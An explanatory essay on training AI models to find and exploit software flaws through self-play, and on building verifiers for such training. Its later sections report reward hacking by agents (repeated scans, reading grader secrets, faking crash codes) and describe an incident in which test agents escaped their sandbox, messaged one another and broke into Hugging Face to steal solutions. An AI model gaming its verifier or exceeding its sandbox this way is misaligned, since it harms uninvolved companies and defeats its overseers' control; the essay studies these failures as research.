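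Pentest-R1 trained a small open model for penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. In the first stage, the model learned from more than 500 written walkthroughs of attacks, with rewards for matching what the experts did. In the second, it attempted CTF puzzles and learned from the results, including how to recover from its errors. Its developers found that it needed both stages. The trained model solved 15% of Cybench, or six tasks out of 40, and 24.2% of AutoPenBench, a set of penetration-testing exercises. The training puzzles, like those of the other projects, did not adapt to the model. A random-crypto puzzle is new each time, but an ordinary program makes it from a fixed recipe, so the puzzles don't become harder as the solver improves, as they are meant to in proposer-solver self-play.

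### Catching up or getting ahead

These experiments leave two possibilities. Security training may only bring weak models up to a level that strong models reach through general training. Or it may help models of any strength, in which case the strongest models have abilities that security training has not yet brought out.

The catching-up explanation fits most of the published results. After CTF-Dojo, the best student scored 31.9%, close to the 30.3% of its stronger teacher but still well below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Zhuo and colleagues had not trained. Newer general models have since outperformed all of these, so a developer who spent 2025 training a small security model would have done better to wait a year for a general one. According to *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, while the CTF-Dojo model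 solved 17.5% of the full 40.

This comparison does not clearly separate general programming skill from security training, because "general" is a marketing term, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview may both have been trained on security exercises. Cybench also cannot measure further improvement in Mythos Preview, which already scores 100%.

One result in CTF-Dojo suggests that security training does more than fill gaps. If it only filled gaps, the strongest student model should have gained least, because it had the fewest. But the 32-billion-parameter model gained 9.9 points, while the two smaller ones gained 5.6 each. Its score was also still rising almost in a straight line when the examples ran out. This is modest evidence of room for improvement, because even the largest student was weak by current standards and was still learning to do what its teachers could do. GPT-6 Cyber is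 more relevant because it started from one of the strongest models in the world. However, OpenAI trained it to stay within its permitted scope as well as to find flaws, and OpenAI's description of its own product is not a controlled comparison.

A controlled comparison would start from several versions of a model, from weak to strong, and give each two kinds of further training with the same amount of computing. One copy would practise on security tasks and the other on ordinary programming tasks. If S is the success rate on new security tasks, the benefit of specialised practice for a starting model m is

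B(m) = S(m after security practice) − S(m after programming practice)

B should shrink towards zero as m gets stronger if specialised training only helps weak models catch up, but stay well above zero if strong models have unused ability. A third copy, trained by self-play on security tasks, would show whether tasks that adapt to the model are better than a fixed collection. The test tasks would have to be newer than anything in the training data and hard enough that no model solves them all. The researchers would also have to remove refusals from every copy, or they might mistake willingness for skill, which would be an easy mistake to make with GPT-5.6 Sol's 2%.

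Researchers should count the tasks a model solves within hundreds of attempts as well as on the first, because repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. Only success on tasks that the model never solved before self-play would suggest that practice had taught it something beyond its existing range.

No outside group can afford to do this with the strongest models, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such an experiment. A cheaper approximation is already possible because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are closely related. AISI had access to Astra with its safeguards disabled for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If AISI ran GPT-6 Cyber under the same conditions, on tasks that Astra usually fails, the difference between the two models' results would give a first estimate of what OpenAI's security training added.

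## What self-play on code has achieved

Nobody has published that comparison, so the best evidence on self-play comes from ordinary programming. Several groups have trained models on programming tasks that the models invented, and a computer can check the results, as it can with exploits. A few smaller experiments have also set attackers against defenders.

### Puzzles that a model sets itself

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model without giving it any exercises written by people. The same model sets the problems and solves them, and Python, a common programming language, serves as the verifier. Every problem involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

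- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that makes the program produce a given output.
- **Induction:** write the program from a short description and some examples of its inputs and outputs. Further examples, which the solver has not seen, test the answer.

Abduction is the closest of these to hacking, because a fuzzer also searches for an input that produces a particular result in a program, a crash.

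Training began with a single program that returns its input unchanged. To set a new problem, the model looks at a few of its earlier problems and tries to write something different. Python runs the new program and rejects it if it fails, uses certain risky functions or gives different outputs on two runs. If the program passes, its output becomes the answer key, so nobody has to write one. The model then attempts the problem several times. As proposer, it earns the usual 1 − s for problems that are hard but possible.

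The main test used a programming model with 7 billion parameters. Its average score on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 existing mathematics problems, scored 1.8 points lower. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.2 for the 7-billion one and 13.2 for a 14-billion one.

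The training contained no mathematics problems, yet the 7-billion-parameter model improved by 15.2 points in mathematics and only 5.0 in programming. A model from the same family with conventional training scored 37.0 in mathematics, close to the self-play model's 39.1. Self-play may therefore have mostly taught the model to use knowledge it already had.

### Planting bugs and repairing them

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) criticise Absolute Zero on the grounds that someone who could learn only by typing into Python would learn the quirks of the language but none of the knowledge contained in real software projects. (Yuxiang Wei led this work at Meta, and Boyi Wei led the $36 experiment on hacking agents.) Their method, Self-play SWE-RL, released in December 2025, has one model plant bugs in real projects and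 repair them.

As the proposer, the model gets a sandbox that contains a project's code and the other software it needs. Nobody tells it how to run the project's tests or what bugs the project has had. It has to work out the first for itself, and then hands in five files:

1. A script that runs a selection of the project's tests.
2. A list of the test files involved.
3. A small program that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures.
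4. A patch that introduces the bug.
5. A patch that removes or weakens tests that would have caught the bug.

The fifth file imitates real software, where bugs remain because no test catches them. The solver can also use the file in reverse to learn what the correct code should do, without a description in English.

An automatic check then decides whether the bug is valid. Enough tests must pass on the original code, enough of those must fail once the bug is in place, and weakening the tests must make some of the failures disappear. The bug must also involve a minimum number of files, and when the system restores the changed files one at a time, each restoration must make at least one failing test pass. This stops the proposer from padding a small bug with irrelevant changes.

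The same model, with different instructions, then acts as the solver. It receives the damaged project, the weakened tests and the reversed fifth file. The system deletes the project's history beforehand so that the solver can't look up the original code. After each repair, the system restores the original tests and runs them, so the solver gains nothing by tampering with the tests. A repair earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

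The proposer's reward, r, depends on s, the share of attempts that fix the bug:

r = −1 if the bug fails the automatic check

r = −α if s = 0 or s = 1

r = 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise

Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8 and typically gave the solver eight attempts. If exactly one succeeds, s is 0.125 and the proposer's reward is 1 − 1.8 × 0.125 = 0.775.

| Successful repairs out of eight | Proposer's reward |
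|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.1 |
| 7 | −0.575 |
| 8 | −0.8 |

A bug that the solver fixes exactly once pays best, but aiming for one is risky. If each attempt has a one-in-eight chance, all eight fail 34% of the time and the proposer loses 0.8. For a bug that each attempt fixes with probability p, the average reward is

1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

The last term is the chance that every attempt fails, multiplied by the 1.8 points the proposer loses when that happens. The proposer's average score peaks at about 0.37 when p is about 0.26, and is 0.16 when p is one in eight. The proposer therefore does best with bugs that the solver fixes about a quarter of the time.

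The instructions to the proposer mattered too. When Wei and colleagues simply asked it for a bug, it tended to make one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1, which taught the solver little. Asking it to delete substantial pieces of code while keeping the project running worked better. Mixing such deletions with bugs made by undoing past changes from the project's history worked best.

A solver trained on bugs made by deleting code mainly learns to fill gaps, so Wei and colleagues added "higher-order" bugs. When the solver fails to repair a bug, its failed repair becomes part of a new task. The code then contains both the original damage and the solver's own mistake, as it might when a programmer breaks one thing while trying to fix another. They stopped after one such round because further rounds were more likely to duplicate existing bugs.

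### What the repair training gained

The experiment started from a 32-billion-parameter programming model that Meta had not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 problems.

Wei and colleagues also trained the model in the usual way, on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected, using the same sandboxes and settings. The self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. This is impressive because both benchmarks describe problems in English, which the self-play model had never practised with. But the method still depends on people, who wrote the projects, their tests and their histories, and much of the text the model first learned from. It was also expensive, since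 a standard run used 512 H100 chips, compared with one in the $36 experiment.

Two further comparisons suggest that the model benefits from both planting and repairing bugs. Training it only to plant bugs made it worse at repairs. Training it only to repair a fixed set of bugs saved from earlier self-play worked less well than the full method. Fresh bugs therefore seem to help, which supports the argument that a fixed set of exercises limits learning.

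However, when Wei and colleagues replaced the carefully designed reward with +1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, the results were nearly as good. They suspect that a success rate estimated from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the proposer much about difficulty. This weakens the analogy with AlphaZero, whose opponent improved exactly as fast as it did. The benefit here may come mainly from a steady supply of new and varied bugs. If so, a large enough collection of bugs generated by a program that never adapts might work nearly as well, but they did not test that.

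### From bugs to vulnerabilities

Self-play SWE-RL could not plant the museum's vulnerability. Suppose somebody has fixed the thumbnail program by adding a length check, and the proposer deletes that check. The program still makes thumbnails of ordinary photos, so all the usual tests pass, and the automatic validation rejects the change because no test fails.

*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reversed this check. The program must still pass every existing test after a vulnerability is planted, and some input must trigger the vulnerability in the altered program but not in the original. In the museum example, that input could be a photo with an overlong caption. With this method, language models planted 1,034 working vulnerabilities of 63 types in 80 projects written in C and C++, programming languages in which memory errors are common.

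The solver's task would also have to change. The missing tests that help it repair a bug would show it where to look for a vulnerability, so a solver learning to find vulnerabilities should get only the program and have to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The verifier then has to check that the input triggered the intended flaw and not another one. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes training on ready-made real vulnerabilities, notes that complex C and C++ projects can crash in dozens of ways. Its verifier therefore compares the type and location of each crash with those of the intended flaw. Such a strict check would not reward a solver that discovered a genuine zero-day by accident, so developers who wanted new discoveries would have to reward other crashes too.

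In CyberForge, the models that plant vulnerabilities do not learn from the solver's results, so it is not self-play. Lbath and colleagues had a teacher model patch the planted vulnerabilities, then trained smaller models on its successful attempts. This raised their scores on SEC-bench, a test of patching real vulnerabilities, by 3.3 to 14.7 points. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, improved from 58.0% to 64.7% when trained on its own successful attempts, and to 72.7% when trained on a stronger model's instead. On projects in other programming languages, training on its own successful attempts added only 0.2 points.

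### An attacker that hides flaws

The most substantial public experiment of 2026 in which both sides learn comes from Amazon's cloud division. Pahwa and colleagues trained an attacker to hide vulnerabilities in otherwise useful changes to web applications, and a defender to review those changes. The attacker has to complete a real programming task, such as adding a feature, while introducing a given type of weakness at a given place. In other rounds it makes a harmless change of similar size, so the defender can't succeed by flagging everything. In simplified form, the attacker's reward is

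R = F × (1 − q)

For a vulnerable change, F is 1 if the change builds, passes the tests, completes the task and lets a real exploit succeed. For a harmless change, the exploit has to fail instead. F is 0 if any condition is not met. The other quantity, q, is the average probability that four defenders assign to the right answer. If they give a vulnerable change a 90%, 80%, 60% and 50% chance of being vulnerable, q is 0.7 and the attacker earns 0.3.

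Pahwa and colleagues tested the resulting defender on four applications not used in training. Each score below is the mean of the share of vulnerable changes it flagged and the share of harmless changes it let through, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter defender | Score on unfamiliar applications |
|---|---|
| No security training | 55.9% |
| Security examples only | 59.3% |
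| Practice against an attacker that does not learn | 60.8% |
| Practice in a single attacker-defender pair | 61.4% |
| Practice with four attackers and four defenders | 64.8% |

The gain is modest. The same defender scored 87.0% on the application it had trained on. Claude Opus 4.8, which built up a library of written advice without changing its parameters, scored 60.4% on the unfamiliar applications. A separate 9-billion-parameter defender searched whole projects for 172 known vulnerabilities and found 23, including only one of the 31 hardest. It had found seven before training and ten after training on security examples alone.

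False alarms would also be a serious problem in practice. If one change in a hundred were vulnerable and the defender had the same detection rates as on the familiar application, fewer than 8% of its warnings would be correct.

These results concern code review more than hacking, because the attacker doesn't have to search for a weakness. The researchers tell it where an exploitable weakness can go and what type it should be, and it learns only to hide it. No strong public result yet shows one model learning to plant vulnerabilities while another learns to find and exploit them. Self-play SWE-RL does something similar, but with ordinary bugs.

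Other security work uses parts of self-play. *P2Patch* (2026) has one agent patch a vulnerability and another attack the patched program, without any training. In 41% of runs on 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent found a different exploit for the same flaw after a patch had blocked the first. This makes an active opponent a much stricter test of a patch than a single saved exploit. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) trains a model to tell secure code from its own insecure attempts, much as SPIN trains a model to tell human demonstrations from its own outputs. It reports 32% fewer vulnerabilities of types not covered in training.

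### Programs that fight each other

Core War, a programming game from 1984, comes closer to a contest between hackers. Small programs share one simulated memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns executing one instruction each. Any program can overwrite any cell. A program stops running when it executes a fatal instruction, so each one tries to place such instructions where its rivals will execute them. The last program running wins.

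Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used this game to study an arms race. They named it after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A round works like this:

1. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, writes many variations on existing programs.
2. The simulator makes each variation fight all the winners of earlier rounds.
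3. The best programs of several different styles survive, and the model varies them again.
4. The eventual winner joins the list of opponents for the next round.

The language model's parameters never change, so only the programs improve. Even so, evolving programs achieved far more than the model could on its own. Programs that GPT-4.1 mini wrote in one go beat an average of 1.7% of human-written ones. Kumar and colleagues then evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written opponents, without any arms race. For 96.3% of those opponents, at least one program in the collection could win or draw. But a typical program won or drew against only 27.9%, because it had adapted to a single opponent.

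Programs that evolved against a growing list of earlier winners became better at beating a wide range of opponents. One beat 80% of the human-written programs. A longer list also made it much less common for program A to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. Across 96 separate runs, the programs came to behave more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. Behaving alike may be good for winning Core War, but it would be a drawback when searching for unusual exploits.

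Core War is also a poor imitation of hacking. Like chess, it has published rules and an exact simulator. Its programs can also write directly into each other's memory, which modern operating systems prevent. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) applies a similar idea to more realistic software. Coding agents write competing attack and defence programs for simulated robots and self-driving cars, and each side sees the other's previous program before writing its next one.

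### A small network with two learners

Two students at Stanford trained models to attack and defend a working network. The attacker and defender were both based on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and sent real commands to four servers that imitated a small company's systems. The students had planted several weaknesses in each server. The attacker gained more points for each further stage of a break-in. The defender lost the same number of points but gained extra ones for closing weaknesses.

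The trained attacker stole login details in 71% of episodes, compared with 5% for the untrained model. It used them to reach a protected file in 21%, compared with 2%, and once took full control of a server, which the untrained model never did. These figures come from one training run of only about 34 episodes. The students also didn't train a comparison attacker on the same network without a learning opponent, so ordinary reinforcement learning, without self-play, could account for all of the improvement.

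The rewards for intermediate steps caused most of the trouble. A bonus for valid commands led the attacker to scan the network repeatedly, since scanning was safe and always worked. When the students reduced that bonus and penalised repeated scans, the attacker stole login details for another bonus and then stopped. It took full control of a server only after they removed the bonus for stealing login details. Both behaviours are reward hacking, which is a risk of giving partial credit to make long exploits easier to learn. The average reward was also misleading. It was lower for the trained attacker than for the untrained one, because the trained attacker tried difficult steps that usually failed.

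The share of the defender's commands that were valid rose from 51% to 76%. But within an episode, the defender tended to repeat its most reliable fix. In one episode it kept deleting vulnerable pages from the web server while the attacker logged in with a stolen password.

### Why self-play stalls

In chess, AlphaZero always had a suitable opponent and relevant practice. Self-play on code guarantees neither, so training often stops improving the model long before it reaches its limits.

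One common failure is that the problems become too easy. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained a single model by the Absolute Zero method and found that it settled on problems it could reliably write and solve. Its success rate rose to nearly 100% and stayed there, so it had almost nothing left to learn. They then trained four proposers and four solvers, and rewarded each proposer when a separate solver failed. The problems kept getting harder, and the solvers' success rates went up and down as each side caught up with the other. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, the group averaged 27.0% and the single model 17.3%. But each member of the group received as much training as the single model, so the group used several times as much computing.

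Problems of the right difficulty can also be useless for training if they are unrealistic. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), a small model learned by planting and fixing bugs in short Python programs. It got better at first and then worse, especially on bugs made by people, because the bugs it planted became less and less realistic. Plain self-play raised the share of test bugs it could fix from 25.8% to 29.1%. The share rose to 36.1% when the researchers rewarded the proposer, which plants the bugs, for making them resemble a collection of 900 reference bugs made by people and other models, and also trained the solver, which fixes them, on some of that collection.

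For hacking, the obvious reference collection would be past vulnerabilities, but a proposer guided by these would tend to produce known types of flaw. Developers who want an agent to find new kinds of attack may therefore have to accept many unrealistic exercises.

A third difficulty is that one side can stop improving without anyone noticing. Pahwa and colleagues report that a single attacker-defender pair tends to settle on one strategy, after which neither side learns much. But the defender's reward keeps rising, because it gets better at beating an attacker that no longer changes. To check for real progress, they measured each side against opponents frozen at the start of training. Against these opponents, the attacker's success at hiding flaws rose from 19% to 37% and the defender's score rose from 62% to 89%, so both had improved.

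Having several opponents seems to help in other areas too. *GPT-Red* reports that training against several defending models produced more varied attacks than early experiments with only one. Using separate models for attack and defence may also help. *MAGIC* (2026), which concerns attempts to make chatbots misbehave, argues that training one model for both roles pulls its parameters in opposite directions. But Self-play SWE-RL worked with a single model, perhaps because planting and repairing a bug both require understanding the same code.

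More computing would not necessarily solve these problems. Wei and colleagues point out that a clever enough proposer could make the training useless. It could plant code that fails at random about three-quarters of the time, then scramble the whole project so that no solver could find that code. The success rate would stay near the level that earns the proposer the most reward, but the solver would learn nothing. They therefore recommend basing the tasks on many real projects and stopping self-play well before the proposer finds its best strategy. AlphaZero, by contrast, became superhuman by playing its game as thoroughly as possible.

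An agent that searched for flaws in unaltered programs would avoid this problem, because no proposer could tamper with the code. But it would lose a proposer's main advantage, exercises adjusted to the agent's level.

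## Whether success can be judged automatically

An agent that practises on unaltered programs still needs a verifier to score its attempts. An attack can succeed by crashing a program, leaking a secret or taking control of a computer, and each of these needs a different check. Proponents of practising hacking like a game take a good verifier for granted, because an attack seems either to work or not.

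### Four verifiers, from weakest to strongest

The weakest verifier runs the agent's input and checks whether the program crashes. It accepts crashes that are useless to an attacker, such as a program running out of memory and shutting itself down, and it misses flaws that cause no crash. For example, in *ExploitGym*, a test built from 898 real flaws, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 five lines of JavaScript that crashed only a debugging version of Chrome's V8 engine. The ordinary version reported a harmless error, so a crash check there would have rejected the input. GPT-5.4 still turned the input into an exploit that took control of V8, although the exploit failed once the researchers switched V8's usual mitigations back on.

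Developers can improve the crash check by running the same input on a patched copy. If only the unpatched program crashes, the input has probably triggered the flaw that the patch removed. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) does this for 41 known flaws in V8. The method can't confirm a zero-day, because nobody has patched it yet.

A memory-error report is stronger evidence. AddressSanitizer, the tool Anthropic's testers use, would report the museum's overlong caption at the first character past the reserved space, even if the program would otherwise have kept running. But some dangerous flaws don't cause an illegal memory access at first. For example, V8 translates JavaScript into machine code while a page is running, and a flaw can make it produce the wrong code. Lee and Brumley found that crash checks and memory-error tools usually miss this. AddressSanitizer also can't be used to judge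 finished exploits, because it stops the program at the first illegal access. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild their C and C++ programs without such tools before agents could exploit them.

A captured flag shows that a secret has left the place meant to protect it, and the same check works for almost any target. But the flag doesn't show how the agent got the secret. ExploitGym requires the agent to exploit one particular flaw, so Wang and colleagues call a flag "necessary but not sufficient" and also check which flaw the agent used.

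| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 |

In most of the other cases, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw close to the intended one. Occasionally it decided that the intended flaw could not be exploited and searched the rest of the program. All of these results would be useful to an attacker, so they are a problem only if the flag is meant to measure skill at exploiting a particular flaw. A more serious problem is that an agent can sometimes get the flag without attacking the target at all, for example by finding a published solution.

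The strongest verifier requires proof that the agent controls the program. In ExploitBench, the grader generates a random string, and the exploit has to make V8 pass that string to the operating system in a way that ordinary JavaScript cannot. Lee and Brumley also blocked two cheats that early versions allowed. An agent could read the grader's secrets from its files, or make V8 exit with the code that normally signals a crash. The test is so strict that it rejects some real exploits, including any that work only two times out of three. It also relies on details of V8, so another target would need its own test.

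### The easiest flaw

David Brumley is a Carnegie Mellon professor whose team won DARPA's 2016 contest for automated hacking systems. He also works for Bugcrowd, a security company that supplies some customers with up to 10,000 training environments a month. In *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, Brumley (2026) recommends teaching models the way he teaches students, with harder and harder targets and tasks that require doing more with each flaw. Bugcrowd builds environments around zero-days it found itself, so that models can't just remember published exploits.

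The verifier has to match the skill being taught. In Lee and Brumley's main test, Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the 41 flaws and Mythos Preview triggered 37, which makes the first model look about two-thirds as good as the second. But Mythos Preview took full control through 18 flaws and Opus 4.7 through none. (Brumley's talk gives Mythos Preview 30 instead of 18, and he did not explain the difference.)

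A crash is a poor reward even for an agent that is only learning to find flaws, because real programs usually contain several. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts on a program with three flaws, and causes 300 crashes through the first flaw, 30 through the second and three through the third. If every crash earns the same reward, about 90% of the rewarded attempts teach the agent to find the first flaw again. Brumley says this happens with every leading model, and that it stops the models from learning to find harder flaws.

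Developers could tell the agent which flaw to look for. According to Brumley, many tests do this by supplying a backtrace, a list of the functions that were running when the program crashed. The agent then has to read only a function or two, so it doesn't learn to search a whole program.

They could also write practice programs with exactly one flaw each, but it is hard to avoid adding others by accident. Brumley says that DARPA spent $60 million designing its 2016 contest, and half of the hand-built programs still contained unintended flaws. In the final of DARPA's 2025 contest, the competing systems found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

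### Models as judges

Brumley also advises against letting a language model decide whether an attack succeeded because, in his experience, models always report success. A program that runs the exploit and checks the result is less likely to report a false success.

However, a separate model can judge a narrower question well. After an agent captured a flag, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the record of the attempt and decide whether the agent had used the intended flaw. Two of the researchers had labelled 58 such attempts by hand. GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58 and Claude on 56. Claude's two mistakes were both among the 28 attempts that exploited the wrong flaw, so it wrongly accepted 7% of those. Only a Claude judge checked Mythos Preview's results, so the count of 157 successes may be slightly too high.

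A judge with a perfect score on 58 cases may still make mistakes. One that is wrong 5% of the time would get all 58 right with probability 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5%. A few wrong verdicts are tolerable in a test, especially if people settle the cases where two judges disagree, as they did for most models in ExploitGym. Wrong verdicts do more harm in training, because each mistake in the agent's favour reinforces whatever fooled the judge.

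### Auditing a whole program

Brumley's remedy for the easiest-flaw problem is an audit, which asks the agent to find every flaw in the program. The agent doesn't know how many flaws there are, if any, and has to submit an input that triggers each one. The verifier runs the inputs and calculates precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall, the share of known flaws that the agent found.

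Suppose a program has five known flaws and a model reports four, of which three are real. Then

precision = 3/4 = 75%

recall = 3/5 = 60%

Brumley multiplies the two, although he has not published a complete formula. Their product alone is 0.45. The table compares this with other ways of answering.

| What the model reports | Precision | Recall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The easiest flaw only | 100% | 20% | 0.20 |
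| Three real flaws and one false one | 75% | 60% | 0.45 |
| Three real flaws | 100% | 60% | 0.60 |
| 100 guesses that include all five flaws | 5% | 100% | 0.05 |

The model can't score well by repeating the easiest flaw or guessing wildly. But the fourth report might describe a real flaw that is missing from the answer key. A verifier with a fixed key would count it as false and give the model 0.45, instead of the 0.60 it would have got by leaving the flaw out. Training would then teach the model not to report new flaws it finds.

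Brumley therefore allows new flaws to be added to the answer key. If the fourth input triggers a new flaw, the verifier adds it to the list, which now has six. Precision becomes 100%, recall becomes 4/6, and the product rises to 0.67, so reporting the discovery raises the model's score. Another model that found only the same three original flaws drops from 0.60 to 0.50, so developers have to recalculate old scores before comparing models. Recall also remains an estimate, since nobody knows how many flaws are still missing from the list.

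The verifier also has to detect when two inputs trigger the same flaw. Brumley's compares backtraces, as Microsoft and Apple do when they sort crash reports. This method can fail with the museum's overlong caption, because the program crashes wherever it next uses the overwritten data. Two slightly different photographs could produce different backtraces and be counted as two flaws. An agent rewarded for each new flaw would have an incentive to produce such variations. Brumley gave no figures on whether models trained on audits become better at finding flaws than models rewarded for any crash.

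### Flaws that need a written rule

A crash detector would not have caught a recent flaw in pyzipper, a Python tool for encrypted archives. PentesterLab's *Reward hacking, shrinking harnesses, LLM-first SAST and agents that cheat* (2026) explains that one wrong operator made the tool choose a format that keeps a checksum of the original file, a short number calculated from its contents. The encryption still worked, but an attacker could use the checksum to test guesses about a small or predictable file. The same newsletter mentions a flaw in the web server NGINX that let users bypass an authorisation check. A security team found it with open models, so AI can discover such flaws even though no ready-made verifier exists for them.

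A program can check for both kinds of flaw once somebody writes down the rule that they break. For pyzipper, the rule is that an encrypted archive must not contain a checksum of the original file. For the museum's photographs, it might be

may_read(visitor, photo) = public(photo) or owner(photo) = visitor

To test this rule, a verifier can create two accounts and use the first to upload a private photograph containing a random code, which serves as the flag, as in a capture-the-flag contest. The agent gets the second account. If it can report the code, it has read a photograph it had no right to see.

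Some business rules can be checked the same way. The museum's ticket shop should never refund more than a customer paid, so the verifier can compare each customer's total refunds with their total payments after each attempt. This works whether the agent cancelled one ticket twice or found a trick that nobody had thought of.

Detecting memory errors also requires a rule, but AddressSanitizer can apply the same one to thousands of programs. Developers would have to write and test new rules for each ticket shop, so practising on permissions and business rules is possible but takes more work.

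The rules also have to specify what access and information the attacker starts with. According to PentesterLab, agents that have to prove a flaw is exploitable may quietly change the target's settings or use information a real attacker would not have. To rule this out, the verifier can repeat the attack on a fresh copy of the target, with only the access the attacker is supposed to have.

Somebody at the museum still has to decide what the rules should be. Someone who reserves every free ticket for the school holidays and never turns up breaks no rule about payments, but the museum would want to stop them. If a curator opens a private photograph to deal with a complaint, they break the rule above, and the sensible response is to correct the rule. Both cases show the ambiguity that Schneier described.

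### The Hugging Face intrusion

A verifier for hacking is itself a computer system that the agent could hack, a problem that chess never had. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company while trying to cheat on a test.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models, without many of its usual safeguards, to measure the most they could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got out of their test environment, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and broke in to get them from its database. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

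Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords, keys and a limited amount of internal data. They also used accounts on four other services and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network.

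Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the break-in to law enforcement, before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the main intrusion. It then stopped the test, locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still paused.

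The break-in did not improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents already had the correct flag, which they had worked out from ExploitGym's public code. But they had read that a flag was not enough and believed the verifier would check which flaw they had used, so they kept looking for genuine solutions to copy.

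Adding a stricter check is therefore not enough by itself. The flag alone was too easy to fake, but believing there was a second check gave the agents a reason to steal. A verifier has to be secure as well as accurate, which means keeping its secrets and the reference solutions out of the agent's reach. That is difficult when the agent can find zero-days in the surrounding software, as these agents did.

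Impossible tasks made matters worse. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of them may have no solution. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Nobody was training the agents during the test, but earlier training may have encouraged them to cheat. OpenAI found that one agent had exploited a flaw in the test, copied a program it was supposed to recreate, and earned a reward for doing so. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI did not train a comparison model without those rewards.

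OpenAI now plans to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. But this reward also needs a verifier, and it is hard to prove that a flaw can't be exploited. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged that a flaw could not be exploited. If developers reward stopping too generously, models may abandon difficult tasks they could have solved.

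### Where hacking has a clear win condition

Exploiting a memory error on a private copy of the software has almost as clear a win condition as chess, provided that the agent can't tamper with the verifier. When the task is to find memory errors, a program can confirm each one but usually can't show that none remain. A program can also detect broken permissions once somebody has written the rule, and violations of business rules that it can check by counting. People still have to judge whether an unforeseen use of a system is an abuse.

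An intruder in a live network can confirm that it has reached a file, but not that it has gone unnoticed. A victim who detects the intrusion has good reason to keep quiet while investigating, so an agent can't reliably learn from real intrusions how well it hid.

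## Whether practice carries over to real software

Even with an accurate verifier, an agent can learn tricks that work only on its practice targets. Three public tests, each closer to real software than the one before, give some idea of how serious this problem is. DARPA's 2016 contest used programs written for it, its 2025 contest used real projects with planted flaws, and ExploitGym uses flaws that real projects actually had.

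### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA built a simplified operating system, DECREE, for its 2016 all-machine contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge. LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), from the group that ran the human contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, explains how DECREE differed from ordinary Linux. Programs on DECREE could make far fewer kinds of request to the operating system and could not open or create files. A program that started in the same state and received the same input always executed the same instructions and accessed the same memory.

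Real programs are less predictable than those on DECREE. The museum's thumbnail program, for example, reads a settings file, shares its machine with other software and may behave differently when two photographs arrive at once. On DECREE, a machine could model everything a program did and replay any attempt exactly, much as AlphaZero could with a board game. A referee program also counted an attack as successful only if it took control of a register, one of the processor's small internal stores, or read a secret from private memory. The referee ran each attack against the other teams' copies, checked that patches had not broken or slowed the program, and gave every patch to all the teams to study.

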